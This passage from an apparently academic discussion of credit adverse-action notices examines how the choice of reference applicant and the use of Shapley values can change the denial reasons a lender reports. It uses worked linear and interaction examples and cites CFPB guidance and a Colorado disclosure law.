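Nair and colleagues allow any approved applicant as the reference. Their demonstration used the 75th percentile of every feature, which gave a risk far below the 25% limit. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference close to the limit fits the law better, because the lender should use the notice to explain why it refused this applicant instead of approving her. The CFPB's first example method also compares applicants with people who barely passed.

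The choice of comparison can change the stated reason even in a linear model. The lender's applicant, with an income of 60 and debts of 30, scored 20 when she needed 25. Someone with an income of 50 and debts of 20 would just pass. Compared with that person, the applicant gains 5 points on income and loses 10 on debt, so the stated reason is debt. Compared with someone who has an income of 120 and debts of 20, she loses 30 points on income and 10 on debt. The notice would then list income first, although she earns more than someone the lender would approve.

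We agree that a reference near the limit serves applicants better, but the law doesn't require one. The CFPB's second example method compares each applicant with everyone who applied, whether or not they passed.

The law gives less guidance on interactions. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 to the log odds of default, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record.

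| Factor | Shapley value | Improvement if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that gives two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help more. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

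Ranking factors by the last column doesn't always work. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, each would get zero, like savings and a guarantor in the deletion test, and the notice would omit both. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law's purposes are a reason not to use the Shapley ranking in some cases, but they don't supply a rule to replace it.

In the four-factor example, the lender could avoid the problem by naming all four, which the CFPB's guidance allows. That wouldn't work for a model with dozens of interacting features. Another approach is to show applicants the data as well as the reasons. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes. An applicant could then find the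 wrong figure for credit use even if the notice didn't mention it.
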